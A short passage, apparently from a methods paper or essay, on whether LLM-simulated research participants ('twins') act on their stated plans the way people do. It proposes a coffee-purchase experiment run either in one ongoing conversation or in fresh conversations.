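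Whether simulated people have such a gap is also uncertain. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that models may link what a persona reports to what it does more closely than people do, and would then behave as if people did what they said. If so, a twin that planned to buy 13 cups from Java Coffee would buy about 13 there, and its actions would show the same reversal as its answer.

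The coffee question could test this if a twin made its 20 purchases one at a time, with each one added to the conversation. Copying would make the twin return to whichever shop it chose first, with or without the card, so the researchers would also need a version with each purchase in a fresh conversation that states only how many cups the twin has bought so far. If the card made twins plan to buy more from Java Coffee but actually buy less there in both versions, the rule they stated and the rule they acted on would have opposite signs.
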